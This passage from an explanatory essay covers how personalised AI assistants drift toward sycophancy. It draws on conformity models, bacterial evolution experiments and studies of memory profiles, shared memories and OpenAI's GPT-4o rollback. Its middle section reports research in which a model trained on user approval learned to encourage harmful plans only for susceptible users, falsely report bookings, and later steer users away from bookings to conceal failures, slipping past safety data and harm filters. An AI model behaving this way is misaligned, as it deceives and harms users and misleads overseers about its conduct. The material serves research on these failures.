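| $\rho = 0$ (one shared model) | 65% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
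| $\rho = 2/3$ | 72.5% | 27.5% | 65% | 35% |
| $\rho = 1$ | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The gap between the two people grows from 30 points to 45 and then 60, but the two models average 50% in every row. If they had started at 90%, their average would have fallen by 40 points regardless of how personalised they were. In this example, personalisation increases the spread but doesn't change the average shift.

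Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 authors with randomly chosen preferences over 10 features. They measured diversity as the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of authors, which is 0 for identical styles and higher for more different ones. Over 200 steps, diversity fell from roughly 0.175 to about 0.057 at $\rho = 0$, but only to 0.171 at $\rho = 1$. At $\rho = 2/3$ it settled near 0.095 for the authors but only 0.041 for their models. This gap follows from the formulas, in which two models always end up $\rho$ times as far apart as their authors. Personal assistants that also learn from the crowd are therefore more alike than the people who use them.

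Diversity also dipped around step 5 and then partly recovered. All the models began with the same style and drew every author towards it before they had learned enough to differ. Researchers might overestimate the lasting loss of variety if they measured people's writing soon after those people started using personal assistants.

The recovery is full at $\rho = 1$ because each model ends up matching its user exactly. There $h_i = 1$ whatever the author's conformity, so $p_i^* = q_i^* = r_i$. Authors can imitate their models as much as they like without losing their own style, because the models write in that same style. For contractions this is harmless. If the features were opinions, the same equations would give the greatest diversity when every assistant expressed exactly its user's views, which is close to what people mean by sycophancy. A high diversity score therefore doesn't show that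 an assistant ever disagrees with its user.

Authors may also conform more than is good for them as a group. In a second part of the paper, each author chooses how far to conform to a fixed shared model, weighing the benefit of a standard style against the loss of their own and the value of standing out from others. Suppose these three have weights of 2, 1 and 1, and the authors differ from the model in unrelated ways. Each author then does best by moving halfway to the model's style, although they would all be better off if nobody moved. This happens because each author ignores how conforming makes everyone else less distinctive. Squared diversity ends at a quarter of the best level.

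These results concern writing style, and the equations don't reward a model for pleasing its author. The models only imitate, so their average can't move beyond what people already write. It could if users rewarded an assistant for more praise than they would ever write themselves. Preferred styles also never change, so there is always some variety to preserve. Thejaswi and colleagues did not fit the system to data, and they warn against reading the simulated values as estimates of real convergence.

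### Twelve populations under one pressure

Biologists have measured both shift and spread in a much longer experiment. In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from ancestors that were identical apart from a neutral marker. Each population lives in its own flask and never mixes with the others, and glucose is the scarce food in all of them. Every day researchers move 1% of each population to fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold over six or seven generations. Most of the populations have now passed 80,000 generations, according to Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*.

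The main measure is fitness, the growth rate of a population relative to a competitor in the same flask. Lenski (2017) reports in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* that a typical population's fitness rose about 70% over the first 50,000 generations, while a typical pair of populations differed by only a few per cent. The populations improved in parallel without any exchange between them.

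The spread persisted, however. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015). The standard deviation in fitness between populations was 4.4% at generation 40,000 and 5.1% at generation 60,000. Three populations whose mutation rates had risen about a hundredfold accounted for part of this spread, but the others still differed clearly.

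Two details don't fit the drift model. First, average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, closer to the 3.9% predicted by a curve that slows down without ever levelling off than to the 1.3% predicted by a curve with a ceiling. The drift model's average levels off at $c$ because each user has a level of flattery that is enough. If some users have no such level, their instances could keep drifting slowly for as long as they learn. Second, the least fit of the nine populations, at least 4% behind all the others, also gained the least over this period. Lenski and colleagues suspect that its earlier mutations left it with fewer ways to improve. In the drift model, by contrast, an instance that is further behind moves faster if targets are equal.

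Separate populations can also reach similar results through different mutations. In populations with normal mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered proteins fell in 2% of the protein-coding genes, but two populations almost never had exactly the same mutation. Two instances of a model might likewise become equally flattering through different stored notes or different changes to their weights, so a fix that worked for one might fail for the other.

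Populations diverged far more in abilities they did not need in the flasks. *Repeatability of Evolution*, from the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), compares growth on glucose with growth on maltose, a sugar made of two glucose units. After 2,000 generations, the populations varied at least ten times as much on maltose as on glucose. Some later lost the ability to grow on maltose, and the mutations responsible also made them resistant to a virus they had never encountered.

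The drift model gives one reason to expect this. If approval neither rewards nor punishes a trait, random nudges accumulate, and the variance of their total grows to $t\sigma^2$. With the numbers above, the standard deviation reaches 1 after 100 steps, while for a rewarded trait it never exceeds 0.23. Side effects can add to these differences, as they did with maltose. So instances that look alike on everything users care about may still differ on things no user rates, such as how they handle a rare emergency.

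The most famous divergence involves citrate, which has always been in the medium but which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to do so at about generation 31,000, and Lenski reports that none of the others had by generation 66,000. A shortage of mutations doesn't explain the difference, since billions had arisen in every population. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023) describes replays of evolution from earlier stages of this population, which showed that the change depended on the population's history. Its bacteria had already adapted to feed on acetate, a waste product of other cells, and this seems to have made slight access to citrate useful when it had previously been harmful.

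The new ability then changed the environment. Cells that ate citrate released three other substances, and both they and a surviving group that couldn't eat citrate evolved to feed on those. The ecosystem went from one limiting food to at least five. A fixed target can't represent a learner that changes the conditions it learns from. An assistant could change its own conditions in a similar way if a new habit led its user to bring it different problems.

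The bacteria differ from AI instances in two important ways. First, mutations arise at random, and the bacteria that grow faster leave more descendants, whereas an instance changes in response to feedback on its own behaviour. Copying popular instances and dropping the rest would be closer to what happens in the flasks. Second, the flasks are as alike as the researchers can make them, so $u_i$ is zero for every population. The bacteria can therefore show how much chance and history separate learners under one pressure, but not how much further different users would push them apart.

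### Language models trained more than once

Language models offer a closer comparison, because researchers can train the same model several times and change only the random seed, the number that fixes such things as the order of the training examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five such runs for each pairing of a model with a dataset and measures how readily the resulting models went along with harmful requests. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, though by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights scored from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five seeds. Some of that range comes from randomness in the answers rather than in the training. Even so, the models all shifted substantially in the same direction, and their scores visibly differed without any difference between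 users.

The spread between runs doesn't always grow steadily, as it does in the drift model when all instances learn at the same speed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much models' predictions for each token differed at successive checkpoints in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. After an initial phase of nearly uniform predictions, the models converged sharply, diverged sharply, and then slowly began to converge again. Larger models reconverged faster, and smaller ones never did. The models also agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. These runs started from scratch, so they are only a rough guide to copies of a finished model. But they suggest that measuring the spread only once early and once late could miss a rise and fall in between.

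## What happens when an assistant adapts to one user

In those training runs, copies of a model differed only by chance. In experiments with real or simulated users, the users also want different things, and the model knows different things about them. Most of these experiments use the same weights for every user and change only the text the model reads before it answers, much as today's assistants do with stored memories.

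### One set of weights, two kinds of conduct

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model directly on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and used language models to simulate users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the model. The team then trained the model to make the best-rated conversations more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and began the next round with the updated model.

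In each of four test settings, an assistant could win approval by behaving badly. In *therapy-talk*, users want support for something harmful that they are tempted to do. In *action-advice*, users are undecided about a harmful step, and those who take it enjoy it at first and rate the assistant's later messages more highly. In *booking-assistance*, the booking tool fails. Users can't see the failure and don't like to hear about it. In *political-questions*, users reveal an opinion and reward agreement. Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged harmful plans, left out their risks, reported bookings it had not made and endorsed whatever political view the user's question implied.

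Every user in this first experiment rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy-talk, so Williams and colleagues repeated that setting with a mixed population and put a description of the user's character in the assistant's memory. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while still advising the other 98% appropriately. To illustrate this, the team gave the trained model two nearly identical requests from a man who wanted help with his temper. The model offered to look for the causes with him when the memory described him as independent, but blamed his family and staff when it described him as gullible.

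Even such a small minority can be enough if the model can recognise its members. Suppose a harmful answer gains one point of approval from a susceptible user and loses one point with anybody else. A model that can't tell the groups apart would lose 0.96 points on average by giving harmful answers to everyone, so training discourages them. But if the model can give harmful answers only to susceptible users, it gains a point in 2% of its conversations and loses nothing in the rest. A smaller minority gives training fewer examples to learn from, but the best-rewarded behaviour stays the same. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way, because the model usually knows nothing about them and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

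If the model always encouraged harm with the susceptible 2% of users and never with the others, its average rate of harmful answers would rise by 2 points, with a standard deviation between users of 14 points. Spread between users would make up 98% of the average squared distance from the release checkpoint. If all users were susceptible, the average would rise by 100 points and the spread would be zero. So the same training method can shift all instances equally or change them almost entirely by spreading them apart, depending on how much users differ and whether the model can recognise the difference.

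An assistant's behaviour can therefore also vary between users without separate weights. The trained model's weights can produce both kinds of conduct, and the memory stored for each user determines which one appears. Separate copies might end up with a similar pattern, with 2% behaving badly. But each of those copies would have to learn the behaviour from its own user, whereas the shared model can behave badly with a new susceptible user in the first conversation.

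The experiment made susceptible users easy to recognise, because the memory described their character. In follow-up tests where half the users were susceptible, the model could also tell the two groups apart by arbitrary traits, subtle differences in the first message or the user's next reply, though less well in some cases. No real people took part. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers, which seems plausible, but they don't estimate its size.

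### Tests and safeguards that missed the problem

Standard tests barely detected the targeted behaviour. On a test of whether a model adjusts its answers to suit the user's beliefs, where higher scores mean more sycophancy, the original model scored 0.14. After therapy-talk training, the score was 0.21 when all users were susceptible and 0.13 when only 2% were. The test questions contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Checking conversations similar to those used in training works better when the harm is overt, but usually only the developer has such conversations.

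Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk. But they lowered the sycophancy score to 0.06, less than half that of the original model, so a developer who looked only at the score would have thought the model safer than before.

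As a second safeguard, another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and filtered out the harmful ones before training. The team tried a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed much of the overtly harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model instead learned to talk users out of the booking, which also avoided admitting the error and was harder to notice.

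### What a memory profile does to agreement

An assistant can also become more agreeable without any training, by reading about its user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* with 38 students at American colleges. For two weeks, the students asked the team's chatbot whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 queries each. The team then turned each student's chat history into a memory profile.

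Next, the team asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts taken from Reddit posts. Other readers had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with that student's profile. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong, so evasive answers counted too. The last two columns of the table show changes in percentage points.

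| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

GPT 4.1 Mini's rise of 16 points is large given that only 27% of its answers contained any criticism before it had the profile. In each of the first three models, the profile eliminated between half and two-thirds of the critical answers. GPT 5.1 did not become measurably more agreeable with the profile, so reading about a user does not always have this effect.

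Some of the increase did not depend on the user. When Jain and colleagues replaced the students' conversations with unrelated synthetic ones of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The memory condition also included an instruction to personalise, which may have mattered more than the facts in the profile. Strictly, the estimates describe students who were neither men nor liberals. Gender and politics made no significant difference, which suggests that the shift was broadly shared, though 38 people are too few to rule out moderate differences between groups.

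Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger but more artificial test. Their SycoDrift test set has 3,298 messages written for 953 invented personas, each meant to prompt a model to agree inappropriately with a claim the persona might make. Fourteen models answered every message after reading different kinds of text. The table shows how each kind of text changed the average rate of inappropriate agreement, compared with the message alone.

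| Text before the message | Change in points |
|---|---|
| The persona's profile | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same persona | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A conversation with a persona, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long technical conversation | −1.45 |
| Another persona's profile | little change |

All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when a profile of the person making the claim came directly before the message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A conversation with a persona also increased agreement, even when it came from someone else's history, but someone else's profile alone had little effect. Personal conversation in general therefore seems to make models more agreeable, and a matching profile adds to this.

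Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its sycophancy rose by at most 21.4 points in SycoDrift, less than half the 45-point rise that Jain and colleagues found. SycoDrift also covers factual claims, while Jain's team counted any answer that failed to suggest a fault, so the results are better evidence that sycophancy rises than of how much it rises in everyday use. *PersistBench* (2026) also found an increase. In its control experiment, five models gave sycophantic answers to about 30% of 200 questions with memory off and substantially more with it on. The grader saw the stored memories in both conditions, so it may have overcounted sycophancy when memory was off, which would make the measured gap too small.

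The way a user writes can matter more than the profile. In SycoDrift, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement and 14.0% of those that signalled a lot. After a long conversation with the matching persona, these rates were 34.3% and 16.8%, so the average rose and the gap shrank slightly. If users differ consistently in how they take disagreement, their assistants will differ in sycophancy before any of them has learned anything.

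### Adviser or debating partner

A profile's effect also depends on what the user asks the assistant to do. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly chosen personas with details such as age, education and personality, but no instructions on how to use them. An AI judge then compared each personalised answer with a generic answer to the same request. The table shows how often the personalised answer had more of a trait, so 50% means no difference.

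| | Personal advice | Moral judgement | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 66% | 64% | – |
| Hedging and deference | 70% | 68% | – |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 27% | 51% | – |
| Openness to the position of a user who disagrees | – | – | 73% |

In the first two settings, personalised answers were warmer and more tentative. But when giving personal advice, eight of the nine models were also more likely to question how the user had framed the problem. In a debate, the models became more open to the user's side. Kelley and Riedl suggest that personal details reinforce whatever role the model has taken on. A model acting as an adviser can use them to diagnose a problem, while one acting as a conversational peer may give more weight to getting along.

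A single sycophancy score could therefore rise for someone who mostly argues with an assistant and stay flat for someone who mostly asks for advice. Two instances with the same profile could score differently because their users talk to them about different things.

Kelley and Riedl's moral judgement results are hard to reconcile with those of Jain and colleagues. Both teams used Reddit conflicts in which readers had blamed the poster. Kelley and Riedl found that a persona didn't significantly change how any of their nine models assigned responsibility, while Jain's memory profiles made three of five models much less likely to suggest any fault. The results differ possibly because Jain's team told the models to personalise. That instruction might change the verdict, while a profile alone might mainly change the tone. However, the models and personas also differed, and neither team varied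 only the instruction.

Kelley and Riedl also had one model, Qwen3 235B, debate a copy of itself for ten rounds. Telling the model its opponent's persona did not make it abandon its position more often unless the opponent also drew on invented personal experience in each reply. That isn't clear evidence of deference to a person, since the opponent's arguments also changed and some may have been more persuasive.

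### Similar habits, different answers

In most of these tests, models become more agreeable on average when they know more about the user, but the views they agree with depend on the individual. Jain and colleagues also had two models explain policies on ten political topics, with and without access to a student's conversations, and asked the student how closely each explanation matched their own views. Reading the conversations made no significant difference overall, but it did when the model could infer the student's politics from them. When a model inferred a student's views very accurately, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own position on a four-point scale than when it couldn't infer any views.

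A student who only asks about statistics homework may therefore get an assistant that excuses their behaviour in a quarrel but doesn't mirror their political views, while one who often discusses the news may get an assistant that does both. GPT 4.1 Mini guessed political views at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%, so political mirroring would affect only some users.

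Models can also flatter some users more than others. In the debate tests, Kelley and Riedl found that models were more open to the user's position if the persona seemed to want validation. The user's mood also matters. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 accounts of personal conflicts, first as a story about someone else and then as the user's own message. When a model had blamed the narrator in the first version, it withheld that judgement from the user in 28% of cases for Claude and up to 46% for Llama. The opposite change was much rarer in every model.

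Li and colleagues then told the models about the user's recent mood. Most models withheld even more criticism, especially from lonely or distressed users. For Gemini, the increase was 17 to 25 points. Often the models avoided giving a verdict rather than taking the user's side. All seven models lean toward withholding criticism, but more with some users than with others, so instances that learn from different users would all shift the same way on this trait, by different amounts.

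Memory can also narrow the range of answers that one user sees. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*MemBubble*, 2026) took preferences from real conversations and wrote open-ended questions on related subjects that did not require an answer fitting the preference. Six models answered each question ten times under five memory systems, and a judge grouped answers that would be equally useful to the user. All ten answers fell into a single group for about 6% of questions without memory and about 34% with it. Memory reduced class entropy, which is 0 when all the answers are equivalent and rises as they spread over more groups, by 34.1% on average.

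When the models read the entire conversation history instead of a few retrieved memories, entropy was about the same as with no history, so the information alone did not cause the change. Models seem to overuse memories when they are given only a few.

Variety within one instance is different from spread, which compares one instance with another. Suppose an assistant without memory recommends four kinds of film about equally often. With memory, the photographer's assistant might recommend only nature documentaries and the accountant's only thrillers. Each user would then see less variety, but the two instances would differ more. If both assistants settled on thrillers, each user would still see less variety, but the instances would stay alike. Tan and colleagues don't compare users, so their results fit either outcome.

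Approval may also limit personalisation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compares answers that use personal memories with answers that don't. When the model was instructed to personalise cautiously, people preferred the answer with memory 43.3% of the time. This fell to 38.7% with ordinary instructions and 34.6% with aggressive ones. With the aggressive instructions, people preferred the answer without memory 49.3% of the time. An instance trained on such votes might learn to use its memories sparingly. But approval could reduce clumsy personalisation while leaving flattery in place, because people can easily notice when an assistant keeps mentioning their hobbies and may find it harder to notice when it has stopped criticising them.

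### Separate weights for each user

The memory studies all used profiles and conversations that describe users, but no one chose or revised this material based on what the users approved of. The studies therefore show how knowledge of a user changes a model's answers, which is only part of learning from approval. Williams and colleagues did train on approval, but they trained a single model for all users.

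Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) report the closest measurements of separately trained weights in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* They examined small sets of added weights, each trained on one user's past examples for tasks such as classifying texts or writing in the user's style. From one group of users, they extracted 32 directions in which the weights tended to change. These directions made up 0.8% of the available dimensions but accounted for 54% to 68% of the squared size of the changes for other users, compared with less than 1% for random directions.

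Even with this overlap, instances can change in opposite ways, because a direction in this sense is a line and an instance can move either way along it. If one instance's politics move one unit to the left and another's move one unit to the right, a single direction describes both changes completely, although the average hasn't moved. Sui and colleagues also measured how much strengthening each of eight shared directions would help on different queries. On one task, the rankings of the directions by this measure had an average correlation of 0.40 between queries from the same user but only 0.06 between queries from different users. On another, the figures were 0.145 and 0.008. Users' weights changed along similar lines, but the changes that helped one user were a poor guide to which would help another.

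The same team built a system in which everyone shares the main components and each user adds only eight numbers. It scored better on all 12 measures than a method that trained 4.19 million weights per user. So even if developers train something for each user, they may not need a separate model for each one to make instances behave differently.

Some evidence suggests that people would like such training. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which users preferred answers from models fine-tuned on user preference data to answers from unpersonalised models or models given the user's details in a prompt. The result doesn't show how much fine-tuning changed the models or whether it made them more sycophantic.

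No published experiment appears to have trained many instances from one release checkpoint, each on its own user's approval, and measured both their average shift and the spread between them. Such an experiment would ask every instance the same questions at several points during training, so that differences in what users ask would not be mistaken for differences in what the instances had learned. The questions would need to cover agreement, engagement-seeking, opinions and some traits that no user rates. The experiment would also need at least two copies for each user, trained on the same feedback with different random seeds. If copies trained for the same user differed as much as copies trained for different users, the spread would be due to chance rather than to the users' tastes.

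## When instances share weights, training data or memories

The instances in such an experiment would learn separately throughout. In practice, developers train new versions on feedback from all their users, and many instances may read the same notes. *Pooling* means combining what instances have learned into shared weights, training data or memories. It usually makes instances more alike, but it preserves some lessons much better than others.

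### What an average keeps

Suppose learning has shifted one trait in each of 1,000 instances. Instance $i$ has shifted by $x_i = 0.2 + u_i$, where 0.2 is the shared lesson and $u_i$ is the user-specific one. The user-specific lessons are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so they are typically much larger than the shared lesson. About 42% of the instances have shifted in the opposite direction from the shared lesson, and anyone comparing a handful would probably see no common trend.

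Now the developer replaces every instance with the average:

$$\bar{x} = 0.2 + \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} u_i.$$

The second term has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03, so the result is almost certain to lie between 0.1 and 0.3. All 1,000 users get this result, including the about 420 whose own instances had moved in the opposite direction.

Pooling leaves the average shift at about 0.2, but it removes the spread and makes the shared lesson much easier to train on. The shared lesson is a fifth the size of the typical user-specific lesson in one user's feedback, but about six times the size of what remains of the user-specific lessons after averaging. A preference too weak for one instance to learn reliably can therefore be obvious in the pooled data. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor face this problem with Composer, where the reward is so noisy that they need large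 batches of user reactions to make progress.

The average also depends on who supplies the feedback. If 100 heavy users with an average lesson of 1.1 give half of all the feedback, and the other 900 users have an average lesson of 0.1, the average lesson is still 0.2 per user but 0.6 per piece of feedback.

Averaging the weights of neural networks doesn't necessarily average their behaviour, so the example needs to be checked by experiment. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) ran such a check with BERT, a small language model that they trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They inserted markers into some reviews so that a simple rule, such as which marker came last, revealed the correct answer. Six copies of the model each learned a different rule. The average of the six sets of weights did little better than chance on any of the rules, but classified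 ordinary reviews better than the separate copies had. In another test, two copies had one rule in common and one rule each of their own. Their average kept the common rule with a small loss of accuracy and mostly lost the others. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) reports that merging image models also preserves shared knowledge and interferes with the rest.

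When Zaman and colleagues trained a single model on all six datasets, it forgot only a few of the rules, so pooling the data erased less than pooling the weights. One likely reason is that a model trained on all the data can learn when each rule applies. The model that encouraged harmful plans only when its memory described a gullible user had similarly learned which users to encourage.

### Ratings collected in one reward model

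In the most common form of pooling, which Meta used with heart reactions, one reward model learns from all users' ratings, and they all get the chat model trained with that reward model.

Pooling users' ratings can cancel out their opposing opinions while preserving their shared preference for agreement. The combined ratings of the two users who disagreed about vaccines would favor neither view, but Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can still learn from such data that agreement is good. Instances of a chat model trained with that reward model share the same weights, but they can still tell the two users opposite things, because a user's question often reveals their opinion.

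OpenAI's update of GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case of user approval pooled into one model. The company described it in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, later that week, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's models learn from several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Other changes were meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

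Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Neither post compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it isn't clear how much that signal contributed.

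For example, suppose the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.2 points and a new thumbs signal raises it by 0.5. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.13 points. Changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 makes flattery raise the combined score by 0.01, although each signal's own score for flattery is unchanged.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. But the trial measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are themselves forms of approval, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and released it. Nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and no test required for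 release measured it.

The update reached users on April 24 and 25, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Pooling had spread the problem to everyone at once, but it also meant OpenAI had only one model to replace. If each instance had learned the habit in its own weights, going back to the release checkpoint would also have deleted everything useful it had learned from its user.

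Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a release even when live trials look good, and try some models on volunteers first. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Because a single default could not suit everyone, it promised to let users choose between personalities.

### One variant's outputs as training data for all

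A developer can also pool what variants of a model have learned by reusing their outputs. One variant writes answers, the developer keeps some, and the next model learns to imitate those, usually through *supervised fine-tuning* (training on examples of good answers).

A model trained to imitate several instances mixes their habits more than it averages them. If the photographer's instance recommends only nature documentaries and the accountant's only thrillers, a model trained equally on both sets of answers might recommend each kind about half the time to every user. A habit shared by every variant keeps its full strength, but one found in only one small variant is diluted unless the selection of examples favours it.

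ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins are the clearest example of a habit that spread beyond one optional variant of a model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company first noticed the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and an investigation of its verbal habits found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming. Both words became much more frequent with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they clustered in "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose instructions asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension.

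ChatGPT's Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

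OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as training went on, mentions of the creatures also increased in samples without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if mentions tripled from 30 to 90 per 10,000 answers with the instructions, they might have gone from 1 to 3 without them. The most direct explanation is that all the personalities run on the same weights, so rewarding one changed the others.

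Reusing the model's outputs as training data could then reinforce the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic, and the model produces the tic more often. Some of these answers are then used for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the tic even more likely. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It did not report how much of the spread came from shared weights and how much from reused answers. Giving instances separate weights would prevent only the first kind of spread, so a tic could still pass between them through reused answers.

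OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of the training data. Filtering out only Nerdy's answers might not have been enough, since a third of the goblin mentions in ChatGPT came from other answers. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, that suppressed the mentions.

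The case shows that a trait rewarded in one variant can spread to others and outlast that variant. It doesn't show that traits rewarded by user approval spread this way, because OpenAI had designed the reward to produce a personality. Goblins are also unusually easy to trace, whereas flattery that spread in a similar way would have no single word to search for.

### Memories that many instances read

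A shared memory needs no training. One instance writes an entry after talking to its user, and other instances retrieve it when they get a similar request. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes MemClaw, a commercial service that lets a fleet of AI agents read and write common memories. The paper lists ways such a memory can fail, including outdated entries that keep spreading and missing records of where an entry came from.

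Unlike an average, a memory store can hold contradictory lessons. An instance that retrieves one may follow it completely, so a single user's lesson can reach other people undiluted. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. Someone else later asks for last year's patients, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong number without warning.

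To measure how often this happens, the team wrote 34 harmless conventions of this kind and tested them on agents running on GPT-4o. Some agents queried two hospital databases with a shared memory, and others worked in a simulated Slack workspace where everyone's history stayed visible. Each convention came before up to three related tasks for other users, which the agent had completed correctly without the convention. The convention changed the outcome in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. These rates apply when a conflicting entry is relevant to the task, and give little information about how often that occurs in ordinary use.

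One of the Slack conventions began when a user praised the agent for ending a summary with an "Action item" line and asked it to do so every time. When another user asked for a summary of two websites, the agent added an action item that nobody had requested. Conventions of this type, which mostly concern formatting, affected 20% of the Slack runs, compared with 83% for changed meanings and 67% for changed procedures.

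Yang and colleagues then had a language model remove user-specific conventions from each exchange before storing it. In Slack, this cut the overall rate from 57% to 6%. The rates on the hospital databases fell less, from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the memory also contained program code, which still included the conventions after the text describing them was removed.

Whether sharing helps depends on what the instances share. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated reusable experience, such as how to carry out a booking, from personal preferences. Sharing experience improved average performance on web navigation, personal services and coding for all four models tested. The benefit was largest when a user's own history contained nothing relevant, and disappeared when that history already covered the websites in the test. In the two tests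 that involved preferences, sharing preferences as well made average performance worse than sharing experience alone. An audit of failed answers found that agents had applied other users' preferences, even though labels showed whose preferences they were and the instructions forbade using them.

Their system also edits lessons before sharing them. It replaces details specific to one user with general guidance and merges overlapping entries. In three coding tests, this left 40, 17 and 1 shared entries, compared with more than 460 in each test when the system only added entries. The shorter lists gave better results. This editing is roughly like averaging weights, because it drops what is peculiar to one person and keeps what is useful to many. But it might not remove lessons that reflect a widespread taste for praise. A note that users respond well to answers that open with a compliment looks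 like reusable experience and isn't specific to one user. Hu and colleagues scored whether agents completed tasks and followed requirements, which would not reveal an increase in praise.

Memory entries may also favour agreement with the user before they are shared. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes tests of five models and three memory systems on invented conversations in which users expressed misconceptions. The models were more sycophantic with a memory system than with the plain chat history, and the step that extracts memories from conversations substantially increased the effect.

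### Could values spread too?

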